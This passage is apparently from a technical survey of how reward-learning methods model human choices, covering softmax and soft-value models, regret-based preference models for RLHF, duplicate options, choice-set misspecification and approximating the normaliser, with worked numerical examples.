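| Safe action rather than the gamble | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| The separate route, when all three routes are equally good | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Soft action values assume that the person will also choose by softmax at later steps. This raises the value of the future, even though later mistakes reduce the reward collected, because the model counts the entropy of each choice as a benefit alongside the reward. For example, at a junction with roads worth 2, 1 and 0, a softmax chooser with β = 1 collects 1.58 on average, yet V_soft is 2.41, which is more than the best road is worth. The 0.83 difference between V_soft and the average reward is the entropy of the choice.

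The same thing happens with the short cut through the estate. Its soft value is 2.13, so the soft model gives it a probability of 0.56, even further from what a driver aware of their own mistakes would do. The entropy term could represent effort saved by choosing loosely if careful thought takes effort, as in Ortega and Braun's argument, but it is hard to see what the person gains if the noise is plain carelessness. The term can add as much as log(n)/β at each decision with n options, and this accumulates over long sequences, so it matters most when β is low and there are many options.

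The main formal argument for the soft model is about prediction. Ziebart and colleagues proved in 2010 that, among models given only the average features and how the world responds to actions, theirs has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss. This holds when the predictor receives each state only as it arises. The result supports using the model to forecast behaviour, but it does not show that the fitted rewards match what the person wants.

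They also tested the model on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that could hover optimally, added noise to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. An earlier method looked for a cost function that made these flights optimal, but none existed, so it produced poor controllers. A controller optimised for the soft model's cost function did at least as well as the noisy flights by the true cost, and often better. The test shows that allowing for mistakes helps, but it did not compare soft action values with Q*, and it used noise added by the experimenters rather than a pilot's own mistakes.

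Both versions remain in use. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer called the soft model the most popular formulation at the time, while Bajgar and colleagues use Q*. Skalse and Abate analyse the two as separate models of behaviour.

Some researchers prefer to avoid using a likelihood. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that fitting by likelihood tends to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, including their habitual mistakes. Using several imperfect demonstrators, they construct datasets on which a maximum entropy method returns a reward function that misjudges the best behaviour by a fixed amount, while their own method can come arbitrarily close to the right answer. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to ranked demonstrations can fail in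 the same way.

Their alternative returns to inequalities like Ng and Russell's but loosens them, keeping every reward function under which each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount. It assumes nothing about the shape of people's errors, but someone has to state the amounts, and an amount that is too small could rule out the true reward function.

### Control as inference

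The path formula and the soft Bellman equations also arise in research called control as inference, which treats choosing well as a problem of updating beliefs. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches a yes-or-no variable called "optimal" to each step and gives "yes" the probability exp(reward). Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them ensures that. Levine then assumes that every step was "optimal" and uses Bayes' rule to work out which actions the person probably took.

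To apply this to the gamble, we subtract 3 from each payoff. The safe action then has reward −2, so it is "optimal" with probability e⁻² = 0.14. The gamble is "optimal" with probability e⁰ = 1 if it wins and e⁻⁶ = 0.002 if it loses, or 0.50 on average. If the two actions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person gambled is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.14), or about 0.79. This is the path formula's answer, and it is wrong because being told that things went well is evidence that the person gambled and won, but gives someone who has yet to choose no reason to expect a win.

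The label "optimal" is therefore misleading, because a lucky gamble always gets it, while the safe action, which is the better decision, gets it only 14% of the time.

In Levine's equations, the error appears as a different average over chance outcomes. Exact inference gives

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(V(s′)),

in which one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones. Levine's remedy is to let the assumption of success change the actions but not the probabilities in the world. Among the patterns of behaviour that obey this restriction, the one closest to the exact answer maximises expected reward plus entropy, and its action values satisfy the soft Bellman equations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes the optimism as an artefact of exact inference.

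The framework treats planning from known rewards and inferring rewards from behaviour as two questions about the same probability model, so researchers can use existing approximation methods for both. However, it does not specify what belongs in the exponential. The textbook treatment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows the reward, the action value or the advantage, which is an action's value minus the value of the state.

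### Comparing stretches of behaviour

People often find it easier to judge behaviour than to demonstrate it. A researcher might show someone two short clips of a car and ask which they prefer. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call such clips segments. Nearly all the work they survey, including that of Christiano and colleagues in 2017, applies the Bradley–Terry model to the total reward within each segment:

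P(segment 1 over segment 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G₁ − G₂)))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the summed rewards, which ignore where a segment starts and ends. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches a goal, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2, so the model predicts no preference. The same problem arises with clips of chess or football if only the final result earns a reward.

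Knox and colleagues propose regret instead. The regret of an action is the value it gives up compared with the best decision available, and the regret of a segment is the sum over its steps:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

The choice model keeps its logistic form but uses regret₂ − regret₁ in place of G₁ − G₂, so people tend to prefer the segment with less regret. If outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle cancel, leaving

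regret = V*(start) − (summed reward + V*(end)).

In one of their examples, two cars move fast near a brick wall. The first heads towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. The second escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Segment | V* at start | Summed reward | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
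| Escaping with a scrape | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

With β = 1, the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first clip with probability 0.88, because it contains no scrape. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the second with probability 0.98, because its driver did as well as possible from a bad position. Most people would surely prefer the second clip, as the regret model predicts.

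The two models coincide when outcomes are certain and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. This covers much of the training of language models, in which raters compare two complete answers to the same prompt. The value at the start is the same for both answers and cancels, and nothing follows, so the difference in regret is simply the difference in reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that the distinction matters more for tasks with many steps. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

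The rule can also be applied to what Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call change in expected return, which is the summed reward plus the value of the end state minus the value of the start state. This equals negative regret when outcomes are certain, but when outcomes are random it also credits people for good luck.

| Segment | Summed reward | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
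| Safe action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble, wins | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gamble, loses | −3 | −4 | 1 |

At β = 1, a person who judges by summed reward or by change in expected return prefers the winning gamble to the safe action with probability 0.88, while a person who judges by regret prefers it with probability 0.27, because it was an unwise decision that happened to pay off. People can plausibly judge either way, as when a gambler's friends congratulate them on the win but still think the bet was foolish. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the wording of the question influence which kind of judgement people give.

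Judging regret accurately is also harder for the person, because they have to recognise the best decision when they see it. A novice watching two chess openings may be unable to do this, although they could easily count the pieces captured.

### Evidence from a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants watched a delivery van move around a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers explained these rewards as sums of money and let participants drive the van themselves. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments.

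After removing people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They knew the reward function participants were supposed to use, so they could test how well each model predicted the answers.

| Model | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50–50 | 0.69 | 50% |
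| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric average. Regret predicts the answers better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. A more direct test also supports regret. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, participants still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more (correlations of at least 0.3), which summed reward alone cannot explain.

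The researchers then hid the rewards from the learning program and tried to recover them from the preferences. With small training sets of roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model more often produced a reward function that led to near-optimal driving. With larger sets, both models always did. The summed-reward model reached that level with the help of a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its performance. Without this batch, it did worse than driving at random.

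This is fairly good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, at least in a simple game whose rules they have just learned. It cannot show whether they judge decisions or outcomes, because the van always went where the driver sent it, so regret and change in expected return made identical predictions. Participants could also easily recognise bad driving in this task, though the researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to find.

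### Learning a policy directly

The regret model is harder to use than summed reward because V* and Q* depend on the reward function being learned. Each time the program updates its estimate of that function, it has to recompute or approximate the optimal values. Hejna and colleagues avoided this in 2023 with contrastive preference learning, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe as using the regret model to learn a policy directly from people's preferences.

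The soft Bellman equations show how this can work. A softmax chooser takes an action with probability π(a | s) = exp(β × (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))). Rearranging gives

V_soft(s) − Q_soft(s, a) = −(1/β) × log π(a | s).

The left-hand side is the soft version of regret, so a program can measure regret by how improbable the action is under the policy. If the same β governs both the policy and the comparisons, the regret model becomes

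P(segment 1 over segment 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(L₂ − L₁)),

where L₁ and L₂ are the sums of log π(a | s) over the steps of each segment. The program can now adjust the policy until it assigns higher probability to the actions in the segments that people prefer. No reward function appears in the formula, and the program never has to solve for the optimal values. The saving has a price if the aim is to find out what someone wants, because the output is a way of behaving in one environment rather than a statement of the person's goals.

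A related problem can arise by accident. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes that they judge by summed reward. The negative of a segment's regret is the sum of its optimal advantages, so a program that fits a sum of rewards to these judgements learns the advantages and treats them as rewards.

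For the gamble, the program would assign 0 to the safe action and −1 to gambling, whether the gamble wins or loses. These numbers lead to the correct choice, the safe action, when the chance of winning is 50%. If that chance rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 2.4 on average and becomes the better choice, but the learned numbers still rank the safe action higher. They reflect which action was best under the old odds and don't include the payoffs needed to work out the new answer.

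### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the choice model better, rather than the reverse. They left the reward function unchanged and tried to influence how participants used it when comparing segments. This could reduce errors even if people's untrained judgements look strange. For example, a participant trained to judge by summed reward would prefer the car heading for the wall, but a program using the same rule would not infer from this that the participant wanted a crash.

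In the first experiment, the researchers showed 39 participants each segment's summed reward and 43 others its regret, without telling them to use the numbers. A control group of 42 saw neither. Both groups that saw numbers gave answers that fitted the corresponding model significantly better than the control group's did. The reward functions learned from their answers also led to near-optimal driving more often at almost every size of training set. This shows that people's judgements are easy to influence, but the method is impractical because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the program is meant to discover.

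A second experiment taught people to calculate the numbers themselves. Each condition had ten participants, who practised with feedback before comparing 50 pairs. Training again improved the fit to both models. Reward functions learned from people trained to use regret led to near-optimal driving more often, but those learned from people trained to use summed reward led to comparatively poor results. Closer agreement with a model does not guarantee that the answers contain the information needed to learn the reward.

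To test whether the training carried over to a new task, the researchers taught participants one of the rules in the delivery game and had them apply it to a spaceship game with different rewards. Those trained on summed reward continued to follow it, but those trained on regret fitted the regret model no better than untrained participants did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning both the regret rule and a new game tired people out. The regret training's failure to carry over is a serious limitation for real projects, because trainers cannot teach the rule using the reward function they hope to learn.

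The simplest intervention changed only the question, which in the control condition was "Which path do you prefer?" The new wording moved answers towards the intended model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

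## Which alternatives the chooser is assumed to have had

In every version of the softmax rule, the denominator is a sum over the choice set, so what an observer can infer from a choice depends on the options the person passed over. Suppose the observer from the first section, who starts out thinking the commuter equally likely to be hurried, scenic or indifferent, sees them take the main road one morning. If all three roads were open, the main road was second best for both a hurried and a scenic commuter, so the indifferent account is most probable at 41%, with 30% for each of the others. If the motorway was closed, the hurried account is most probable at 49%, followed by the indifferent one at 33% and the scenic one at 18%. An observer who doesn't know about the closure will therefore wrongly favour the indifferent account over the hurried one.

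### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues built a general recipe on this point, which they call reward-rational choice. The researcher states the choice set and then a grounding function, ψ, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The grounding function is necessary because people also give feedback by speaking to a robot or pushing it, and a reward function over behaviour cannot score a sentence or a push directly. The softmax rule then becomes

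P(c | R) = exp(β × E[R(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β × E[R(ψ(c′))]),

where c is the chosen option, the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, and E denotes an average, for options that map to several possible behaviours.

| Feedback | Choice set | Behaviour that each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
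| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot's arm | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | All paths that obey the instruction, with equal probability |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does with it in the training environments |

If someone pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the robot can compare the resulting path with the paths that other pushes would have produced. It can then learn that laptops matter, instead of only changing course this once.

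What a robot can infer from an instruction depends largely on what else the person could have said. Suppose a robot at the edge of a pond hears "Do not go into the water". It could obey by walking round the pond or by standing still. A person who wants it on the far side values these at 2 and 0, and a person who wants it to stay put values them at 0 and 2. The instruction allows both behaviours, so its average value is 1 for either person. Either could instead have said "Stay where you are", which is worth 0 to the first person and 2 to the second. At β = 1, the first person chooses the instruction about the water with probability 0.73, and the second does so with probability 0.27. Hearing it is therefore evidence, by 2.7 to 1, that the person wants the robot to cross. If the robot assumed that this instruction was the only one available, both probabilities would be 1 and it would learn nothing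 about what the person wants.

A proxy reward is a reward function that a designer writes by hand and checks in a few environments. Jeon and colleagues treat it as evidence about the true reward, since the designer could check only the behaviour it produced in those environments. In their example, a robot arm must trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. One proxy gave good paths in two training environments, but many other reward functions gave the same paths there. In two new environments, these functions gave different paths, some too close to the person. An improved path and one comparison then ruled out the reward functions that led to bad behaviour.

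The method also applies to switching a robot off, rewarding or punishing it, and evidence that nobody meant as feedback. For example, a carpet with no signs of wear beside a worn path suggests that the people in the house prefer not to walk on it.

The choice set is explicit in a comparison, because the researcher shows the person both options, but implicit in a demonstration, where the researcher has to guess which other paths the person could have shown. Given that guess, one demonstration provides a lot of information, because it counts as evidence against all the other paths. In simulated grids, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative early on and comparisons were better for refining the result later. But they warn that guessing the set wrongly can make the inference worse.

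People also choose which kind of feedback to give. In one simulation, every possible correction would have sent the robot through lava, so the person switched it off instead. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, treating it as a deliberate choice led to high losses.

### Duplicate options

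Even with a correct list of options, the softmax rule can predict choices badly if some of the options are nearly the same. Suppose a car and a red bus are equally good ways to get to work, so the rule gives each a probability of 1/2. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical except that it is blue. The rule now gives each of the three options 1/3, so the buses' combined share rises to 2/3 and the car's falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the colour of a bus should not affect how many people drive.

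The error also runs backwards, from choices to values. If people ignore the paint, they still take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of the car against either bus are 2 to 1, so an observer using the softmax rule concludes that

V(car) − V(bus) = ln 2 / β,

or 0.69 when β = 1, although people are indifferent. With n colours of bus, the imaginary advantage of the car grows to ln n / β.

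Luce's axiom causes this problem because it fixes the odds between the car and the red bus whatever else is available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the derivation from Gumbel noise, the problem arises because each bus gets its own independent noise, so a commuter could dislike the red bus on a given morning and still like the blue one. Duplicating every option equally, as in Yellott's canteen, doesn't change how often each kind of option is chosen, but duplicating only some options shifts probability towards them. The path model favours directions with more routes for the same reason.

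Written answers are especially prone to this, since almost any answer can be reworded. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a case where the inferred preference reverses. Suppose 60% of people like one type of answer and 40% like another, and raters choose among two answers of the more popular type and one of the other. Supporters of the more popular type split evenly between its two answers, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the third answer gets 40%. The softmax rule then scores the less popular type higher, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If raters see one answer of each type, the more popular type correctly scores higher.

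Xu and colleagues reproduced this with a language model trained to score answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave fuller ones. GPT-4 also served as a simulated rater, and it picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each choice in the training data had one answer of each kind, the learned reward picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test pairs. When each choice had three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5, accuracy fell below 50%, because the 70% was split among the three GPT-4 answers. Each was chosen about 23% of the time, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. The raters were simulated and the paper reports one question in detail, but the cause is simple enough that real raters would probably produce the same effect.

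Most developers ask raters to compare two answers, which avoids this particular failure. But *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that near-duplicate answers can still affect the inferred rewards if raters disagree with one another. When every pair appears equally often, the standard way of fitting a Bradley–Terry model, with a small penalty on large rewards, ranks answers by their average win rate against the others in the dataset, and near-duplicates change that average.

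For example, suppose raters prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. A group with mixed tastes could produce these figures, but a single Bradley–Terry rater could not, because the first and third rates would imply a preference for A over C 78% of the time. A wins 57.5% of its comparisons on average and B wins 55%, so A gets the highest reward. If a reworded copy of C is added, A's average falls to 56.7% and B's rises to 60%, so B gets a higher reward than A even though no rater's preferences have changed.

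Procaccia and colleagues fix this by weighting each answer in the data. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. C and its copy together then get about the weight of one answer. If raters value similar answers similarly, adding a close enough copy has a negligible effect on the fitted rewards.

They tried both methods on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to write the descriptions and simulate three types of rater. Adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but barely changed the scores under the weighted method. They built this dataset to expose the problem and make no claim about how often it arises in practice. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas real datasets often use each answer only once.

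### Letting similar paths share probability

Continuous movements make duplicates unavoidable. A hand reaching for a cup can follow endless paths that differ by a millimetre, and some regions hold many more such paths than others. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, adapted an idea from the economists Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. Their model divides each path's weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

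P(path) ∝ exp(β × reward) / Σ s(path, other path)

The similarity s is highest for two paths with identical features and falls towards zero as their features grow further apart. Bobu and colleagues use a bell curve, proportional to exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between the two paths' features and the bandwidth σ sets how far apart paths can be and still count as similar. The sum includes the path's similarity to itself.

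If similarity is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the car has a crowding of 1 and each of the two identical buses has a crowding of 2. The weights are in the ratio 1 : ½ : ½, so the car keeps its probability of one half. If the buses had a similarity of only 0.5, for example because one was faster, the car's probability would be 0.43, between the one half it gets when the buses are identical and the one third it gets when they are unrelated. With a very large bandwidth, all the options look equally similar and the model returns to plain softmax. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth automatically by fitting a smooth density to a sample of paths.

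In a test of LESS, 77 people recruited online picked a path round an obstacle. In the control group, which saw one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. The other 37 people saw the same paths plus two extra ones on the right, and 41% of them went left. For this second group, softmax had predicted 23% and LESS 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

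This is decent evidence that extra copies of an option attract fewer people than softmax predicts. It is weaker evidence for LESS in particular, because 37 people are too few to estimate the true share precisely. The calculation also treated the three right-hand paths as exact duplicates, but participants favoured one of them.

In the robot-arm study, twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee mug, keeping it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. Nobody knew their true reward functions, so the researchers instead measured consistency, meaning whether the inference stayed the same when they replaced one random sample of alternative paths with another. For single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than softmax with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and no different with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend,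 but the body task did not. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, softmax was more consistent.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because inference with softmax gives too little weight to a demonstration in a crowded region, where there are many similar paths, and too much to one in a sparse region. When demonstrations are pooled, a few from sparse regions can dominate every time, which makes the result consistent but not necessarily accurate. In both halves of this study, consistency is therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

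LESS requires the researcher to specify the features by which people judge similarity, including some that have no effect on reward. A driver may not care which side of a roundabout they pass, but still see "left" and "right" as the two options. In simulations where the robot lacked such features, LESS still inferred rewards better than softmax, though the simulations also used LESS to generate the people's choices. If people notice a difference that the robot cannot represent, the model will merge options that they see as distinct.

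### When the assumed set is wrong

The problems so far arise when the observer knows the options. Often the observer does not, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still lists the assumption that all the options are known as a limitation of learning rewards from demonstrations. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

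Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by how the assumed set differs from the real one, and by whether the person could choose the best option in either set. They then simulated people who gave the best demonstration available to them in four small grids with lava. Regret here is the true reward the robot loses by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so negative regret means the error helped.

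| Assumed set compared with the real one | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds unavailable options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds unavailable options | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 differ only in sign because, if the person would pick the same option from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain. The losses and gains therefore cancel over random pairs of sets in which both orders are equally likely, but not for a robot that always errs in one direction.

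The last row is the severe case. Its median regret was zero, as in every other row, but a few trials with very large regret, the worst at 24.7, raised the mean over 24 trials. Such failures can happen when the person chooses the worst option in the assumed set. Suppose floods close the motorway and the main road, and a hurried commuter takes the river road to avoid an even worse farm track. An observer who assumes the usual three roads were available, and does not know about the track, sees the commuter take the road a hurried person would like least. At β = 1, the observer then assigns a 61% probability to the commuter preferring a scenic route and 8% to the commuter being in a hurry.

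Freedman and colleagues conclude that designers should lean towards assuming a large set of alternatives, which is less likely to omit options the person really had. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend leaning towards a small one. In their example, a person using a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry coffee cannot avoid spilling most of it. If the robot assumes that the person could have kept the cup level, it infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

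Their proof assumes that the person always picks the best option they have. If the assumed set is too large, it may contain something better that the person could not do, and the robot can become certain of the wrong reward function. If the set is too small but includes the person's choice, that choice is still the best option in it, so the robot never rules out the true reward function. At worst, the set contains only that choice, and the robot learns nothing.

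The two recommendations fit different situations. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, adding unavailable options did little damage when the person could take the best action, but it was harmful when they could not, as with the person using the joystick. A designer therefore has to judge how capable the demonstrator is before deciding whether to risk including too many options or too few.

Waiting for people to show the limits of what they can do is slow, because they try to avoid bad demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if the rewards differ by 1, someone with β = 5 who can either tilt the cup or turn it over has at most a 29% chance of turning it over even once in 50 attempts. Their method instead generates alternatives from each demonstration by adding small random deviations, using fewer joystick commands or holding the joystick steadier. These alternatives tend to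 spill more coffee than the person did, which suggests that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

Ten students tested this method on three tasks with a real robot arm. It estimated the intended reward more accurately than a method that assumed people could demonstrate anything and one that used random deviations alone. The students also preferred its results. But every task was designed so that people could not show what they wanted, and a small choice set should help most in that situation. The method might infer the wrong reward from a skilled user who tilts the cup on purpose, because it would compare the tilt only with clumsier movements and could infer that the user wanted the cup level.

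## Computing, approximating and avoiding the normaliser

The numerator of the softmax rule depends only on the value of the option the person chose, but the normaliser is a sum over every available option, and there may be far too many to list. A robot arm can follow infinitely many paths. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about 10^511 different 100-token answers. Researchers either approximate the sum or set up the problem so that the sum has few terms or cancels out.

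### Two normalisers

Bayes' rule adds a second normaliser to the one in the choice model. Written out for a single choice, the posterior is

P(R | choice) = P(R) × [exp(β × V(choice)) / Z(R)] / P(choice).

Z(R) is the sum of exp(β × value) over the choice set, with values calculated under reward function R. P(choice) is the probability of the choice before the observer knows which reward function is true, calculated by summing over reward functions. P(choice) is the same for every candidate R, so it cancels when an observer compares two candidates, but Z(R) differs between them and does not cancel. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, call the problem "doubly intractable" because neither sum can practically be computed exactly when both paths and rewards vary continuously.

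The commuter's motorway trip shows what goes wrong if an observer drops Z(R). With β = 1:

| Values (motorway, main road, river road) | Numerator | Z(R) | Probability of the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 7.39 | 11.11 | 0.665 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 7.39 | 22.17 | 0.333 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 148.41 | 445.24 | 0.333 |

If we used only the numerator, the trip would not favour a hurried commuter (2, 1, 0) over an indifferent one (2, 2, 2), and it would strongly favour an indifferent commuter who enjoys every road more. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which infers a designer's real aims from the reward function they wrote down, describes the normaliser as a form of calibration. The normaliser stops a reward function from scoring higher just because it assigns more reward to everything.

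Leaving out the normaliser can reverse a conclusion. After four days on the motorway and one on the river road, the full softmax rule favours (2, 1, 0) over (2, 2, 2) by 4.3 to 1, but the numerators alone favour (2, 2, 2) by 7.4 to 1.

In an example from Hoegerman and Losey, a person shows a robot the angle at which to hold a cup, and the robot must infer whether they want it horizontal or vertical. The reward function gives lower rewards under the horizontal goal than under the vertical goal at every angle. If the person holds the cup perfectly horizontal and β = 1, the correct calculation gives a 95% probability that they want it horizontal, while omitting the normaliser gives 3%.

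Ramachandran and Amir (2007) merge the two sums. They write the likelihood with a normaliser, then fold it into a single constant for the posterior, which they drop because their sampling method needs only ratios. This is correct for P(choice) but not for Z(R), which depends on R. Their proof that the method converges quickly also uses only the numerator. Later methods that build on theirs, including the two by Bajgar and colleagues described below, keep the sum over actions.

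Dropping Z(R) doesn't affect the inference if it is the same for every candidate reward. Hoegerman and Losey show that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features with weights scaled to a fixed length, this requires the features of all possible paths to form a sphere centred on zero. Real tasks rarely satisfy this, since some paths score low on every feature and others score high.

### The gradient of the likelihood

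A program usually finds the reward function that best explains some choices by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to make the choices more probable. Each adjustment follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, which has a simple form for linear rewards.

Suppose V(a) = w · f(a), where f(a) lists the option's features and w lists their weights. The log-probability of a choice is

log P(a) = β × w · f(a) − log Σ exp(β × w · f(b)).

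Differentiating the first term with respect to w gives β × f(a). Differentiating the second gives the features of each option, weighted by exp(β × value) and divided by the normaliser. Those weights are the model's own choice probabilities, so

gradient = β × (f(a) − Σ P(b) × f(b)).

This is β times the difference between the features of the actual choice and the features the model expects.

Suppose the motorway scores 2 for speed and 0 for scenery, the main road 1 and 1, and the river road 0 and 2. With both weights at zero and β = 1, the model predicts an average of 1 unit of speed and 1 of scenery per trip. A motorway trip has 2 and 0, so the gradient is (1, −1), and the program raises the weight on speed and lowers the one on scenery. Over the week with Friday's slip, the commuter averages 1.6 units of speed and 0.4 of scenery. With the hurried commuter's weights, (1, 0), the model predicts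 1.575 and 0.425. The gradient is nearly zero, so those weights are close to the best fit.

The gradient is zero when the expected features match the observed average, the condition Ziebart and colleagues imposed when they derived their path model from maximum entropy. Zeng and colleagues describe maximising the likelihood and maximising the entropy as dual forms of one problem. In this case, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, so small uphill steps cannot get stuck at a worse one. This is not guaranteed when a neural network computes the reward. The gradient keeps the same form, but the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters replace the features.

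The formula also means that finding the best-fitting reward function requires the average features of paths drawn from the current model, but not the normaliser itself. Most of the methods below estimate that average.

### Exact sums and local approximations

Dynamic programming computes the sum exactly when the number of states is manageable. A driver crossing a grid of 20 by 20 junctions from one corner to the opposite one, without ever doubling back, has about 35 billion routes. But all of them pass through the same 400 junctions. The program gives the destination a weight of 1 and works backwards. At each junction it adds up, over the roads leading out,

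exp(β × reward of the road) × weight of the next junction.

The weight at the start is Z, and (log Z)/β is V_soft(start) from the soft Bellman equations. A second pass runs forwards from the start and uses the resulting choice probabilities to calculate how often the driver is expected to use each road under the model. Those frequencies give the expected features.

The method needs a list of every state and a model of where each action leads, and it must repeat both passes whenever the reward changes. A seven-jointed arm with 100 positions per joint has 10^14 configurations, not counting speeds.

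Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, instead approximate the reward in the neighbourhood of the demonstration. Suppose one number describes the path, such as how far a car is from the centre of its lane. Near the demonstrated position, the reward has a slope g and curves downwards with strength h. If we treat this quadratic shape as though it continued for ever, the sum over alternatives becomes the area under a bell curve, which has a known formula:

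log P ≈ −β × g² / (2h) + ½ × log(β × h / 2π).

The first term penalises reward functions under which the driver could have gained by moving slightly. The second favours reward functions with a sharp peak, because a position near such a peak is less likely to be luck. In many dimensions, a matrix of curvatures replaces h, and the calculation remains feasible.

For example, suppose the reward is −½ × k × (distance from the centre)², and a driver is half a metre from it. With β = 1, the probability density is 0.35 if k = 1, 0.48 if k = 4 and 0.09 if k = 25. A moderate concern for the centre (k = 4) explains the driving best. The numerator alone would be highest at k = 0, which would mean that the driver does not care about the centre.

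Because the method compares the demonstration only with nearby alternatives, the demonstration has to be better than small variations on it but need not be the best path overall. Levine and Koltun present this as an advantage, since people often give locally good demonstrations. The restriction also discards information. If someone steers left round an obstacle when the right side was equally open, the method doesn't use their choice of side as evidence about the reward.

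A cruder shortcut replaces the whole sum with its largest term, exp(β × value of the best option). Hoegerman and Losey prove that the resulting error in the posterior vanishes as β grows, provided that each reward function has a single best path. The result fails when options tie for best, since under values of (2, 2, 2) the true sum is three times its largest term for every β. The shortcut assigns the motorway a "probability" of 1 under both (2, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 2), which restores the ambiguity that the softmax rule was meant to reduce.

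### Estimating the sum from samples

A program can also estimate the normaliser from a sample of paths. In Hoegerman and Losey's cup example, an average over ten random angles was more accurate than the largest term at β = 0.5 and less accurate at β = 5. When β is high, a few excellent paths make up most of the sum, and random samples usually miss them.

Importance sampling draws more paths from the regions that matter and corrects for having done so. If the sampler produces a path with probability q(path), then

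Z ≈ average of exp(β × reward of the path) / q(path).

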